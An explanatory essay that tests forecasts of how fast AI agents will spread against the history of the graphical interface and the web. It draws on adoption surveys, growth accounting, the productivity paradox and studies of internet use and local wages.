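# What Past Interface Shifts Suggest About How Fast AI Agents Will Spread

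## The forecasts about AI agents and how history can test them

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, files and other software, whereas chatbots only reply. If someone asks about a business trip, a chatbot suggests an itinerary, while an agent can look up flights, fill in the booking form and file the receipt. The heads of the companies that build agents have forecast that agents will raise the output of firms, and then of whole economies, within a few years. Other researchers agree that the technology is powerful but expect its economic effects to take decades. People have changed the main way they instruct computers several times since 1980, and economists' records of how quickly each change spread and what happened to productivity afterwards can help test these forecasts.

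### What the forecasters wrote

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might “join the workforce” that year and “materially change the output of companies”. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) reported the forecast on 10 January. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, soon gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples. The forecast is hard to judge because Altman wrote “may” and put no number on “materially”, but a year later the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, treated it as wrong.

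Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, has been more specific. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, he said that AI might bring economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At 10 percent, an economy doubles in a little over seven years. He also found it hard to imagine the AI industry without “trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030”, and he expected AI to spread “much faster than any previous technology”, though not instantly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he again said that AI may end up “altering the economy far faster than previous technologies have”. Both men's companies sell agents, so both men gain if customers and investors believe them.

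The slow forecast comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they classed AI with electricity and the internet and predicted that its transformative effects would arrive “on the timescale of decades”. In September 2025, in a guide on their newsletter of the same name, they predicted that 2027 would look “pretty much like the world in 2025”. They decline to name a year for the transformation because they think people and institutions will decide how it goes. They expect it to be slow even if AI keeps improving, because developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn them, and then organizations and sometimes laws have to change, which can take a very long time. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

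Some economists also doubt the fast forecasts. Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed double-digit growth within a decade, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote for Anthropic's own institute, describes three scenarios, the mildest of which adds less than half a point to GDP growth by 2030.

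These people are partly forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, separates forecasts of technical capability from forecasts of deployment and of social transformation. In a 2023 survey it cites, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Forecasters have moved their dates earlier since then, but the 69-year gap suggests that respondents allowed decades for something other than invention, or that they interpreted two similar questions differently.

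Amodei forecasts both how capable AI will become and how soon it will change the economy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his view that, if the trend continues, AI will within a few years be “better than humans at essentially everything”. He told Patel that he was less sure how long the economic effect would take to follow. It could be one or two years, he said, and he could stretch it to five, although he doubted that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades even if capabilities advance quickly. The history of the mouse and the browser can help with this disagreement over the lag between a working tool and a changed economy, but it can't help predict how capable AI will be in 2028.

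### Agents as the next interface

An interface shift is a change in the main way people give instructions to computers. During the 1980s and 1990s, most users switched from typing commands to clicking on a graphical screen. The web browser then let them use services that ran on other people's machines through a single program, and the smartphone gave them a touch screen they could carry.

In November 2023, Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates said he expected agents to bring the largest change in computing “since we went from typing commands to tapping on icons” (quoted in VentureBeat). According to Fortune (2023), he predicted that within five years people would tell a device in everyday language what they wanted instead of choosing a separate app for each job. Companies that sell agents have taken up the idea, and a Salesforce executive wrote that agents “will become the new user interface”.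 Masoud Makrehchi (2025) offers an academic version in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. In his account, the personal computer automated data processing, the internet opened up access to information, the phone kept people connected everywhere, and AI now automates knowledge work. He adds that each wave automated more, reached more people and spread faster than the one before.

The comparison assumes that an agent is a tool someone uses, which is open to doubt. A graphical screen made spreadsheets easier to fill in, but a person still had to do the work. Amodei thinks AI may be a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier technology, in which case the nearest parallel is a new employee. Patel pressed this point against him in the interview, arguing that an AI can read a company's files and messages in minutes, that its copies can share what they know, and that an employer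 who has tested one copy knows what the next will be like. Companies hire people all the time, though that involves much more trouble and risk. Patel concluded that the more likely reason firms hold back from AI is something the models still cannot do, and that talk of slow diffusion (the spread of a technology through a population) is an excuse.

Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code, his company's programming agent. A developer can install it and start at once, yet start-ups adopt such products many months before a large food distributor does. At the large firm, lawyers must approve the purchase, security staff must check it, an executive must justify spending perhaps $50 million, and managers must plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. All of that delay comes from the organization. The comparison with earlier interfaces makes sense only to the extent that Amodei is right about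 this. Past cases can help decide between the two men, because where firms took years to profit from software that already worked, something other than the software held them back.

History may still be a poor guide in one respect. Firms have had to pay for training, redesigned work, data and new software before they benefited from earlier technologies (economists call this complementary investment), and no earlier interface could do any of that work itself. An agent can rewrite the old program it has to connect to. Amodei remarked that somebody still has to tell the agent to do this, and that this takes time.

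### Measuring use and productivity

The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Depth of use is how much work the technology does for those who have adopted it, measured in hours, tasks or redesigned processes. If a firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and 40 of them use a chatbot, the adoption rate is 40 percent. If each of those 40 uses it for one hour a week, the firm uses the chatbot in 40 of its 4,000 weekly working hours, or 1 percent.

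In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan set the finding that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI beside an estimate that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, adding 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points to labor productivity. Each productivity figure is a quarter of the matching hours figure, so the estimate in effect assumes that AI raises output by 25 percent in the hours when people use it. If growth of 10 percent a year came only from this source, the share of work hours with AI help would have to rise by 40 percentage points every year and would reach 100 percent within two and a half years. Sustaining that growth would therefore take a much larger gain per hour.

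Agents might supply it, and they also make hours a poor unit of measurement. Suppose an employee used to spend four hours a week on a report. An agent now writes it while she does other work, and she checks the result in half an hour. She can finish her old 40 hours of work in 36.5, so her output per hour rises by 9.6 percent, although she spends only about 1 percent of her week with the agent. Counting finished tasks would measure the change more accurately than a survey of hours of use alone, which would badly understate it.

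Adoption rates usually follow an S-curve over time: slow, then fast, then flat. The standard formula is

adoption in year *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed and *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. With a ceiling of 80 percent, a speed of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 10, adoption is about 2 percent in year 3, 6 percent in year 5, 40 percent in year 10 and 74 percent in year 15. Now take a product with the same speed but a ceiling of 20 percent and a midpoint shortly after year 7. In year 3 it also stands at about 2 percent (2.2, against 2.3 for the product that will go on to reach 80). Nobody who saw only the first three years could tell the two apart, and this is the main reason to be careful with early growth rates. Anthropic's revenue, by Amodei's account, went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024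 and to $9 or 10 billion in 2025. He added that the curve cannot go on like that forever, since GDP is only so large. Where it will flatten is something the early points cannot show.

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that sells $1,000,000 of bread with 20,000 hours of work produces $50 an hour. If it sells $1,060,000 the next year with the same prices and hours, it produces $53 an hour, and its labor productivity has grown by 6 percent.

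The bakery may simply have bought a second oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, and it is the part of growth that added inputs do not explain. Economists work it out by growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into contributions:

output growth = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labor's share × growth of hours) + TFP growth

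Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, and that capital earns 30 percent of income and labor 70 percent. Capital then contributes 1.2 percentage points of the growth in output and labor 0.7, which leaves 1.1 for TFP. Labor productivity grows by 2 percent, which is output growth minus growth in hours.

The method also works for a single kind of capital, and economists have used it this way to look for the effect of computers. If computers earn 3 percent of all income and their stock grows by 20 percent in a year, they account for 0.6 of capital's 1.2 points. This is the gain from having more machines. TFP is whatever remains after the subtraction, so it includes any gain from firms learning to work differently with computers, along with every error in measuring output and inputs.

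### The test, and the choice of cases

The same four questions apply to each earlier shift and then to agents.

1. How fast did people adopt it? The answer is the number of years from the first mass-market product to a given share of households, workers or firms. It depends heavily on which product counts as the first, and on whether the survey asked about owning the thing or using it.
2. How deeply did they use it? Hours, tasks and the share of firms that reorganized their work around it are all evidence.
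3. When did productivity move? Labor productivity gives the date, and growth accounting shows how much of the rise came from added equipment and how much from TFP.
4. What else had to be built? This covers networks, software, skills and new ways of working, together with the time they took.

Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long productivity takes to rise visibly after a usable product appears. If it took five years or less in most past cases, Amodei's timetable has precedents. If it took ten or more, his forecast needs a specific reason why agents are different. The best candidates are that agents replace labor outright and that they can do some of their own installation.

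Any such test depends on its reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as the basis for a forecast. Narayanan likens the spread of AI to the electrification of factories, which suggests decades. Patel compares it to hiring, which suggests something closer to weeks. Interface shifts are a narrower class than either and have the practical advantage that surveys and national accounts cover them fairly well. Still, someone who thinks of agents as workers will not accept this choice of class.

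Another difficulty is that people remember the successes. Makrehchi's sequence runs from the personal computer to the internet to the phone to AI, and every technology in it before AI came into wide use. If companies had launched ten new interfaces and three had spread, a list of those three would suggest that new interfaces always succeed and only the timing is uncertain. The cases should therefore include voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. They also offered to replace menus and apps with requests in plain language, much as Gates described agents, but they did not become the main way people use computers. One failure is too few to estimate a success rate from, but it gives some idea of what the early years of a disappointing interface look like.

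Past interface shifts are not independent cases. The web spread over personal computers that people already owned, and chatbots spread over browsers and phones. A later interface can therefore spread faster at first without being any more useful, because its users already have most of what they need to run it.

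## The personal computer and the graphical interface, 1981 to 2000

When IBM began selling its personal computer in August 1981, owners controlled it by typing. To copy a file, they typed a line such as "copy first.txt second.txt" and had to get the word order and spaces right. With a graphical interface, a user instead uses a mouse to point at a small picture of the file and picks "Duplicate" from a menu. IEEE Spectrum's *Of mice and menus* (1989) traced this design back through some 30 years of engineering work. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen attributes its success to the combination of windows, icons, menus and a pointer, rather than to any single invention. Most users then took another ten to fifteen years to switch.

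### From the Star to Windows 95

Xerox sold the first commercial graphical interface on its Star workstation, which came out in April 1981 and showed documents, folders and in-baskets as icons on a simulated desktop. One workstation cost $16,595, and because Xerox designed it to share a printer and file storage over a network, a working office installation cost several times that. IBM's personal computer started at $1,565. Xerox sold about 25,000 Stars, and offices that mainly wanted letters and spreadsheets bought the cheaper computer.

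Apple brought the price down to $2,495 with the Macintosh in January 1984. Apple's *Macintosh Production Introduction Plan* called for making it the “third industry standard product”, after the Apple II and the IBM PC, and assumed that better technology would let Apple compete with IBM for the next 18 to 24 months. Apple sold about 70,000 machines in the first hundred days, but then sales fell. The first model had little memory, no hard disk and few programs. The Macintosh later did well in desktop publishing, but it rarely made up more than about a tenth of the personal computers sold in a year. Apple's technical lead lasted about six years, far longer than the plan had assumed, but the Macintosh still did not become a standard.

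By early 1985, Microsoft, IBM and Digital Research had all announced or released windowing software for IBM-type computers. Microsoft shipped the first version of Windows that November and took well over a year to sell 500,000 copies. It ran slowly on the computers of the time, and few programs used it. *A Comparison of Human-Computer Interfaces in Air Force Organizations* (Morris, 1990) noted that graphical software was also harder and more expensive to write, which kept many developers out of the market.

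Sales took off with Windows 3.0 in May 1990, which used memory better and could still run owners' old typed-command programs. Microsoft sold about 2 million copies in six months and roughly 10 million in two years. In 1993 Microsoft counted 25 million licensed users, when well over 100 million personal computers were in use worldwide. Windows 95 followed in August 1995 and sold about 7 million copies in five weeks and 40 million in a year, many of them preinstalled by computer makers. The graphical interface thus reached perhaps a fifth of all machines nine years after its first mass-market product, and nearly every new machine after about twelve. These are sales figures, and some Windows buyers kept working mostly in their old programs.

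Several well-informed people expected OS/2 to beat Windows. IBM and Microsoft were developing OS/2 jointly, and its graphical interface, Presentation Manager, came out in late 1988. That year Bill Gates said OS/2 was destined to be “the most important operating system, and possibly program, of all time”. An internal Apple briefing, “Interface Competition '89”, also predicted that Presentation Manager would prevail. The forecast was sensible, since IBM dominated business computing. But OS/2 needed more memory than most office machines had, and it ran existing programs badly. Buyers chose the less demanding Windows, even though Microsoft had been telling developers that OS/2 was the future.

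Forecasts of what would replace the graphical interface were less accurate. *Taking Computers to Task*, a 1997 article by the journalist Wayt Gibbs, describes a gathering of chief technologists who foresaw three-dimensional windows, speech recognition, and personal "agent" programs that would haggle for concert tickets. Many in the industry expected these to replace flat windows and menus soon. Researchers presented at least 83 new designs at that year's main research conference on interfaces, but Gibbs found that only nine of the 83 projects had compared how people did real tasks with the new design and with their current method. Only three of those nine designs made people significantly faster. In one of the projects that showed no gain, radiologists dictated reports to a program that was 97 percent accurate, but they finished their reports faster without it.

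### How many workers used a computer

Computer use at work is much better documented than interface use because the US Census Bureau asked workers whether they used a computer on the job. The share who did was 25 percent in 1984, 37 percent in 1989, 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003. The question covered any computer with a keyboard, including terminals wired to a central mainframe, which helps explain why the share was already 25 percent three years after IBM launched its personal computer.

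The standard S-curve formula fits all four figures to within one percentage point if the ceiling is 60 percent, the speed is 0.17 and the midpoint is 1986. At that speed, a technology takes about 26 years to get from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths. A curve with three adjustable numbers will usually pass close to four points, so the fit is weak evidence about the ceiling, but it does show how gradual the process was.

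The time taken to reach the 46 percent mark also depends on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) counts from 1977, when companies first sold personal computers to a mass market, and gets 16 years. Counting from the release of the IBM PC in 1981 gives 12.

In these figures, the graphical interface did not visibly speed up the spread of computers at work. Computer use at work grew by 2.4 percentage points a year between 1984 and 1989, when most users still typed commands or worked on text screens, and by about 2.3 points a year between 1989 and 1993, when Windows took off. More than a third of workers were already using computers before most workers had seen a graphical interface, and the new interface changed how those existing users worked.

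About 8 percent of US households had a computer in 1984, 15 percent in 1989, 23 percent in 1993, 37 percent in 1997 and 51 percent in 2000. Growth sped up from 1.4 percentage points a year in the late 1980s to nearly 5 a year at the end of the 1990s. Easier software may have helped, since people at home had no training department to teach them, but the web reached the public in the same years, and their effects cannot be separated using household figures alone.

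### Timing the mouse against the keyboard

Researchers ran a number of experiments on whether the graphical interface made people work faster. John Whiteside and colleagues at the computer maker Digital Equipment published one such study, *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces* (1985). They gave 76 people, some new to computers and some experienced, the same filing tasks. Each used one of seven products, which worked by typed commands, menus or icons. Users had to display text files, merge them and send them to someone else, with only the product's own manual for help. The researchers timed and filmed them, then questioned them afterwards.

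The products differed greatly, but the differences did not follow the style of interface. Users much preferred one icon system to another. According to Morris's detailed summary of the experiment, no icon system let a beginner produce useful work within half an hour unaided, and people had trouble with the mouse. Whiteside and colleagues concluded that careful design mattered and interface style did not. But they tested whole products, so the comparison did not separate the effect of icons from each product's other strengths and weaknesses. Icon systems were also very new in 1985, so their makers had had less time to correct mistakes.

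Two years later, *A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation*, by Margono and Ben Shneiderman, made a narrower comparison. Shneiderman had coined the term “direct manipulation” for interfaces in which people act on pictures of things, and he was their best-known advocate. Thirty people who had used neither machine practiced on both a Macintosh and an IBM PC, then had to create, copy, rename and erase a file from memory. They took an average of 4.8 minutes on the Macintosh and 5.8 on the PC, a 17 percent saving that was only marginally significant statistically. The difference in errors was much clearer, with 0.8 per person on the Macintosh and 2.0 on the PC. Eighteen people preferred the Macintosh and ten the PC. Almost everyone struggled with the mouse for the first few minutes, and five people never got comfortable with it.

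Matthias Rauterberg's experiment, published in 1992, found the largest gain. He compared a mouse-driven desktop interface with an older one in which users picked from text menus and pressed function keys. Six beginners, who got an hour and a half of introduction, and six experts used each interface, and all 24 people did 20 set tasks. Beginners and experts were both faster with the desktop interface. The experts needed 51 percent less time, even though they had about 3,700 hours of practice and the menu experts had about 7,500. But the expert comparison rests on six people per interface, and the size of the gain varied a good deal with the task.

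In 1995 Géry d'Ydewalle and colleagues found the opposite for experienced users. They observed people doing a word-processing job in WordPerfect 5.1, which showed plain text and relied on function keys, WordPerfect for Windows, or WordPerfect for the Macintosh. All three groups worked at the same speed. Most users of 5.1 ignored its menus and used keyboard shortcuts they had memorized, while the Windows users moved text with menus or a button bar.

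Experience explains part of the disagreement. Beginners need icons and menus to remind them what is possible, but people who have typed the same three keys every day for years don't need the reminder, and reaching for the mouse takes time. Psychologists who measured hand movements separately in a laboratory found that people using direct manipulation spent longer on them and less time on everything else, for the same total as with menus. On this account, beginners gain most because they have the most thinking time to save. Rauterberg's experts don't fit this account. His older interface may have been a clumsy program, whereas d'Ydewalle's three groups used versions of one product. Whiteside's conclusion that the quality of a design matters more than its style explains both cases better than a general rule about mice and keyboards.

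Graphical interfaces did better in surveys than in timed tests. Morris, an Air Force captain, sent 700 questionnaires to staff at two organizations on an Ohio air base and got 454 back. Some respondents used Macintoshes and others used Zenith computers with typed commands. The Macintosh rated better on every measure: time to learn the system, ease of use, satisfaction, number of programs used and help with the job. But Morris relied on people's memories of how long they had taken to learn, and the machines were not assigned at random. Less experienced staff and military staff tended to have the Macintoshes, which could have affected the answers.

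Morris also described two 1988 surveys by Diagnostic Research, in which managers estimated that training took about 20 hours for a user of typed commands and 9 for a Macintosh user. The managers reported 31 hours of technical support a month for each typed-command computer, which is hard to believe because it amounts to nearly a fifth of a full-time job per machine.

Sponsorship is another reason for caution. Microsoft and Zenith Data Systems paid the consultants Temple, Barker and Sloane for a 1990 study, which found that users of graphical software were faster, more accurate and less frustrated. Microsoft then used the results to sell Windows. The findings may be right, but a sponsor can choose which tasks to test and whether to publish the results, so the study would be a poor basis for estimating the interface's effect on the economy.

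Even the favorable experiments imply modest effects on the whole economy. In 1993, 46 percent of workers used a computer. If they did so for ten hours of a 40-hour week, and the graphical interface cut the time for everything they did on it by 17 percent, as in the Macintosh file test, the saving would be 0.46 × 0.25 × 0.17, or about 2 percent of all working hours. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.2 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. Rauterberg's 51 percent would add about 0.6 percentage points a year. Both figures are generous, because workers did not spend all ten hours on tasks like copying files, and a graphical interface does not shorten the time spent thinking about what to write.

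### Computers, pencils and pay

Wages were another measure of how much computers helped workers, since employers should be willing to pay more to workers whom computers make more productive. In a 1993 study of US workers surveyed in 1984 and 1989, the economist Alan Krueger found that those who used a computer earned 10 to 15 percent more than others with similar education, experience and other characteristics. He estimated that the spread of computers explained between a third and a half of the increase in educated workers' wage advantage over those years.

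John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested the method in 1997 with German surveys that had asked about many tools besides computers. They found a wage premium for computer use about as large as the American one. Workers who used a calculator, a telephone, or a pen or pencil also earned considerably more than those who did not, as did people who sat while working. The pencil premium was similar in size to the computer premium.

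Offices had used pencils for generations, and knowing how to use one was not a scarce skill in the 1980s. The likelier explanation is that employers gave pencils, telephones and computers to people whom they would have paid more anyway, for abilities that surveys do not record. Computers may still have been useful, but Krueger's comparison could not distinguish a tool that made workers more productive from one that was given to people in better jobs. The same problem affects any survey in which AI users report higher pay or output than their colleagues.

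Even taken at face value, Krueger's premium implies only a small gain in national productivity. Between 1984 and 1989, another 12 percent of workers began using computers. If each became 10 to 15 percent more productive, output per hour would have risen by 1.2 to 1.8 percent over five years, or roughly 0.3 percentage points a year.

### Solow's paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labor productivity had grown by nearly 3 percent a year from the late 1940s to 1973 but by only about 1.5 percent a year since then. The slowdown coincided with a vast increase in computing power, and economists came to call this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. Productivity growth slowed abroad too. Gibbs reported that it fell from 4.5 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.5 percent in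 the seven richest countries.

In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, used growth accounting to offer an answer. Computers were everywhere but still a tiny part of the country's capital, so even a healthy return on them would add little to growth. Gibbs put hardware at 2 to 5 percent of the capital stock.

If computers make up 2 percent of capital, and capital as a whole earns 30 percent of income, then computers earning an average return would receive 0.6 percent of income. Because computers lose value quickly, they have to earn more than that to be worth buying, so this example assumes 1 percent. If the stock of computers grows by 25 percent a year, it adds a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth (1 percent of 25 percent). Productivity growth often swings by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so a contribution of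 that size is hard to detect.

The 2 percent figure was low despite heavy spending on computers, probably because most of the money replaced old machines instead of adding to the stock. Stephen Roach, the chief economist of the bank Morgan Stanley, calculated that US companies spent 43 percent of their capital budgets on computer hardware in 1996, about $213 billion. An office computer lasts three or four years, while a factory lasts for decades, and Roach guessed that 80 to 90 percent of the spending went on replacing obsolete equipment.

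One reasonable objection to the small-share argument is that the share was larger once related equipment was counted. Sichel himself estimated that software, telecommunications and other office equipment brought the total to almost 12 percent of capital. The Economist's Pam Woodall pointed out that railroads never exceeded about 12 percent, yet they transformed the economy. Growth accounting partly answers this objection, because the stock of telephone lines and photocopiers was growing much more slowly than the stock of computers. Also, the small-share argument explains why computers added little up to the early 1990s but does not predict what they would add later. In a book published in 1997, Sichel expected their contribution not to rise substantially, although the productivity revival that economists date from 1995 was already under way.

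Work built around the new machines may also have come late, though the evidence is shaky. Esposito and Zhang use data on job titles that first appeared in each decade. In 1990, 3.8 percent of US labor was in job titles added during the 1980s, and in 2000, 11.4 percent was in titles added during the 1990s. That pattern suggests that firms needed a long time to invent jobs that computers made possible. But Esposito and Zhang also cite an earlier count by the economist Jeffrey Lin, who used different catalogs of occupations and found a fall from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000.

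### Were the computers simply badly made?

Thomas Landauer, a cognitive scientist who had worked at Bellcore, the telephone industry's research company, argued in *The Trouble with Computers* (1995) that computers had done little for productivity because they were hard to use. He thought economists were overlooking this obvious explanation. In his view, designers added features nobody needed, and companies bought the machines because people liked them. He rejected the idea that statisticians had failed to count the benefits, since the missing output would have had to reach about $1 trillion a year by 1995, or $10,000 for every household. He proposed designing software by watching people work and testing each version on them.

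Some figures from the period support him. Gibbs reported an estimate by the research firm Gartner that a desktop computer that cost about $1,000 a year to buy cost a company $13,000 a year in total. Networking and standard programs took $1,730 of this, technical support $3,510 and network staff $1,170. The largest item, $5,590, was the time employees spent fiddling with the machine instead of working. A survey of 6,000 office workers put the fiddling at 5.1 hours a week, about an eighth of a 40-hour week. These are rough estimates by consultants and software sellers, but even if the true total was half Gartner's estimate, the purchase price was a small part of it.

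The graphical interface had not solved the problem. Microsoft studied people using the version of Windows before Windows 95 and found that almost all of them had trouble with overlapping windows. Nearly half avoided running more than one program at a time because it confused them, and the average beginner took 10 minutes to open a program that was not already visible. *The Windows 95 User Interface* (Sullivan, 1996) describes how the company then repeatedly designed and tested the interface, much as Landauer recommended. Organizations that built software this way for one specific job could gain a great deal. American Express reported that a redesigned screen for authorizing bank transactions cut training from 12 hours to 2 and the task itself from 17 minutes to 4.

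The economist Yannis Bakos reviewed Landauer's book in *Information Technology Spending and Economic Productivity* (Bakos 1996), published in the Journal of Economic Literature. He agreed that software could be much better but rejected the inference that computers were unproductive, since inefficient software can still be faster than working without it. Landauer had relied on comparisons of national computer spending with national productivity, but computers were so small a share of capital that their effect could not be separated from the effects of changes in oil prices, exports and monetary policy. He had also relied on charts in which companies that spent more on computers earned no higher profits. Bakos replied that an economist would expect this, because competition passes the gains on to customers. Landauer had also dismissed a study of 367 large firms that found good returns on computers.

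Bakos had the stronger argument about the national statistics. Landauer's evidence concerns how much of each computer's potential its users were getting, and the experiments mostly support him on that. Ten years earlier, Whiteside and colleagues had found large differences between products of the same style. Still, bad design cannot be the main reason for the slow productivity growth before 1995, because growth picked up after that year while office workers were using much the same windows, menus and confusing folders.

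## The web, 1995 to 2010

US productivity began to recover in 1995, the year the web opened to business, so the web is an obvious possible cause. That spring the federal government retired the publicly funded network that had carried much of the internet's traffic, and private companies took over. In August, Netscape, which made the first widely used commercial browser, went public. Anyone who could point and click in Windows could use a browser with almost no training, on a computer they already had.

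### Workers and households online

According to the government surveys that Esposito and Zhang compiled, 16 percent of employed Americans used the internet at work in 1997, 26 percent in 2000, and 42 percent in both 2001 and 2003. The internet took about six years to reach two-fifths of workers, while the personal computer, by their dating, took 16 years to reach a similar level.

A jump of 16 points in about a year, followed by two years of no change, is an unusual pattern of adoption, and part of the jump may come from how the surveys asked the question. The plateau is easier to explain, because the share of workers who used a computer on the job grew little. It was 53.5 percent in September 2001, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002), and 55.5 percent in October 2003, according to its *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003*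 (2005). About three-quarters of the people with a computer at work were thus already online, and few workers without one had any way to get online there. Internet use had spread quickly through offices that had spent twenty years buying computers, but further growth depended on more workers getting them.

The share of households with internet access rose from 18 percent in 1997 to 50 percent in 2001 and 55 percent in 2003, according to the Benton Institute's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, a summary of Census Bureau data. In 2003, 62 percent of households had a computer, and nearly nine in ten of those were online. Growth then slowed, and access reached about 71 percent in 2010. Broadband spread faster, from only about 4 percent of households in 2000 to half by 2007 and 68 percent by 2010.

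People mostly used the web to look things up. According to *Net continues making inroads in usage* (2005), a news report on the same Census data, the share of adults who got news, weather or sports online rose from 7 percent in 1997 to 40 percent in 2003, and 47 percent looked for information on products or services. Yet online orders made up only 1.8 percent of retail sales in the third quarter of 2003, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series.

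### Email in most workplaces, new processes in one in eight

Firms went online even faster than their employees. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) covers 86,879 commercial workplaces with 100 or more employees. It uses interviews about business technology that Harte Hanks, a market research company, conducted from June 1998 to December 2000. The economists adjusted the older answers to estimate internet use at the end of 2000. They also weighted the sample to represent all US commercial workplaces of that size, which employed about two-thirds of the workforce.

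They distinguished "participation", which meant having basic internet access for email, browsing and sharing documents, from "enhancement", which meant using the internet to change how the business ran. To count under enhancement, a workplace needed at least two serious projects from a list that included internet-based purchasing, customer service, technical support, staff training, a private site for business partners, and software linking a firm's orders, stock and accounts. A factory whose managers emailed their suppliers was participating. It would also count under enhancement if its suppliers could see its stock levels online and its buyers ordered parts through the same system.

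Participation had reached 88.6 percent of workplaces and enhancement 12.6 percent. Forman and colleagues knew of no earlier major technology, including electricity and the telephone, that had spread so fast through such varied industries. But a workplace needed only one connection to count as participating, and only about a quarter of workers used the internet on the job that year. The test for enhancement was fairly strict, and when the economists added workplaces with limited signs of advanced use, the share rose to 23.2 percent. Even on that looser count, more than three-quarters of large workplaces had done little with the internet beyond communicating and reading.

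Participation was above 90 percent in most industries, with retailers lowest at about 80 percent. Enhancement varied much more. It was highest in corporate headquarters and holding companies (27.9 percent) and in media, telecommunications and data processing (26.8 percent), and lowest in restaurants and bars (5.6 percent). Most of the leading industries had also led in computing in the late 1970s. The main exceptions were wholesalers and water transport companies, which had lagged then but now led because they could coordinate shipments electronically.

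Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein attributed the gap between basic internet use ("participation") and advanced use ("enhancement") to the cost of adapting a general technology to a particular firm. Email worked the same way for a bank and a gravel quarry, but a purchasing system had to fit each firm's suppliers, approval rules and old databases. *City or Country* (2004) tested this explanation by comparing locations. If advanced uses required outside consultants and programmers, similar workplaces should have adopted them more often in cities, where such people were easier to hire. After allowing for industry, the paper found enhancement about one percentage point more common in medium-sized and large cities than in rural areas, a noticeable difference when the average was 12.6 percent. Participation was, if anything, slightly more common in rural areas. So the scarce resource was the complementary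 investment needed for advanced uses, which a survey of internet access alone would have missed.

### Whose pay rose

If the advanced uses made firms more productive, pay should have risen faster where firms adopted them. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2009) tests this by comparing the growth of average pay in 2,743 US counties from 1995 to 2000 with the estimated share of workplaces in each county that had advanced internet use in 2000. It adjusts for each county's income, education, population, age structure, patents and home internet use, among other things.

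The average effect was tiny. In a county with the typical rate of advanced use, 8.9 percent, pay grew about a quarter of a percentage point more over the five years than in a county with none. Pay rose about 20 percent in that period. Email and browsing had no clear relationship with pay, possibly because, as the economists suggested, too few workplaces were without them by 2000 to allow a comparison.

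The gains were much larger in 163 counties that had more than 150,000 people and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the presence of computer-intensive industries. Pay there rose by 28.6 percent, and advanced internet use accounted for 6.5 percentage points of that. In all the other counties pay rose by 20.5 percent, and the internet accounted for 0.21 points. The final version, *The Internet and Local Wages: A Puzzle* (American Economic Review, 2012), reports substantial gains only in these 163 counties. They were 6 percent of all counties but held a much bigger share of the country's workers because they were large.

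Rich counties might have pulled ahead in those years for other reasons. The economists checked that advanced use did not predict faster pay growth before 1995, and found that the link in the 163 counties began in 1996. They also used telephone infrastructure costs and other influences on internet investment to isolate investment that was unlikely to depend on local prosperity. These checks make a causal effect more plausible, but they do not fully separate it from the effects of the stock market boom, which began at about the same time, peaked in 2000 and favored the same kinds of places. Payroll records generally count bonuses and exercised stock options as pay, so some of the 6.5 points may come from the boom. The economists reply that the gains extended well beyond technology centers such as Silicon Valley and Seattle.

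*The Internet Is Everywhere, but the Payoff Is Not*, an article in Communications of the ACM, offered three explanations for the concentration. Big cities had the infrastructure and the firms able to make large investments, the technology may have raised the pay only of skilled workers, and city firms could more easily find someone who knew both the old mainframe languages and the new web ones. The article lacked the data on pay by skill within each county needed to distinguish among them.

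*The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) separates workers by skill. It uses a government program that built broadband access points across Norway. Limited funding meant that some areas got broadband years before others, for reasons that arguably had little to do with how well their firms were doing. The paper links the rollout to records of firms' output and workers' pay, and compares what happened as broadband arrived in different places at different times.

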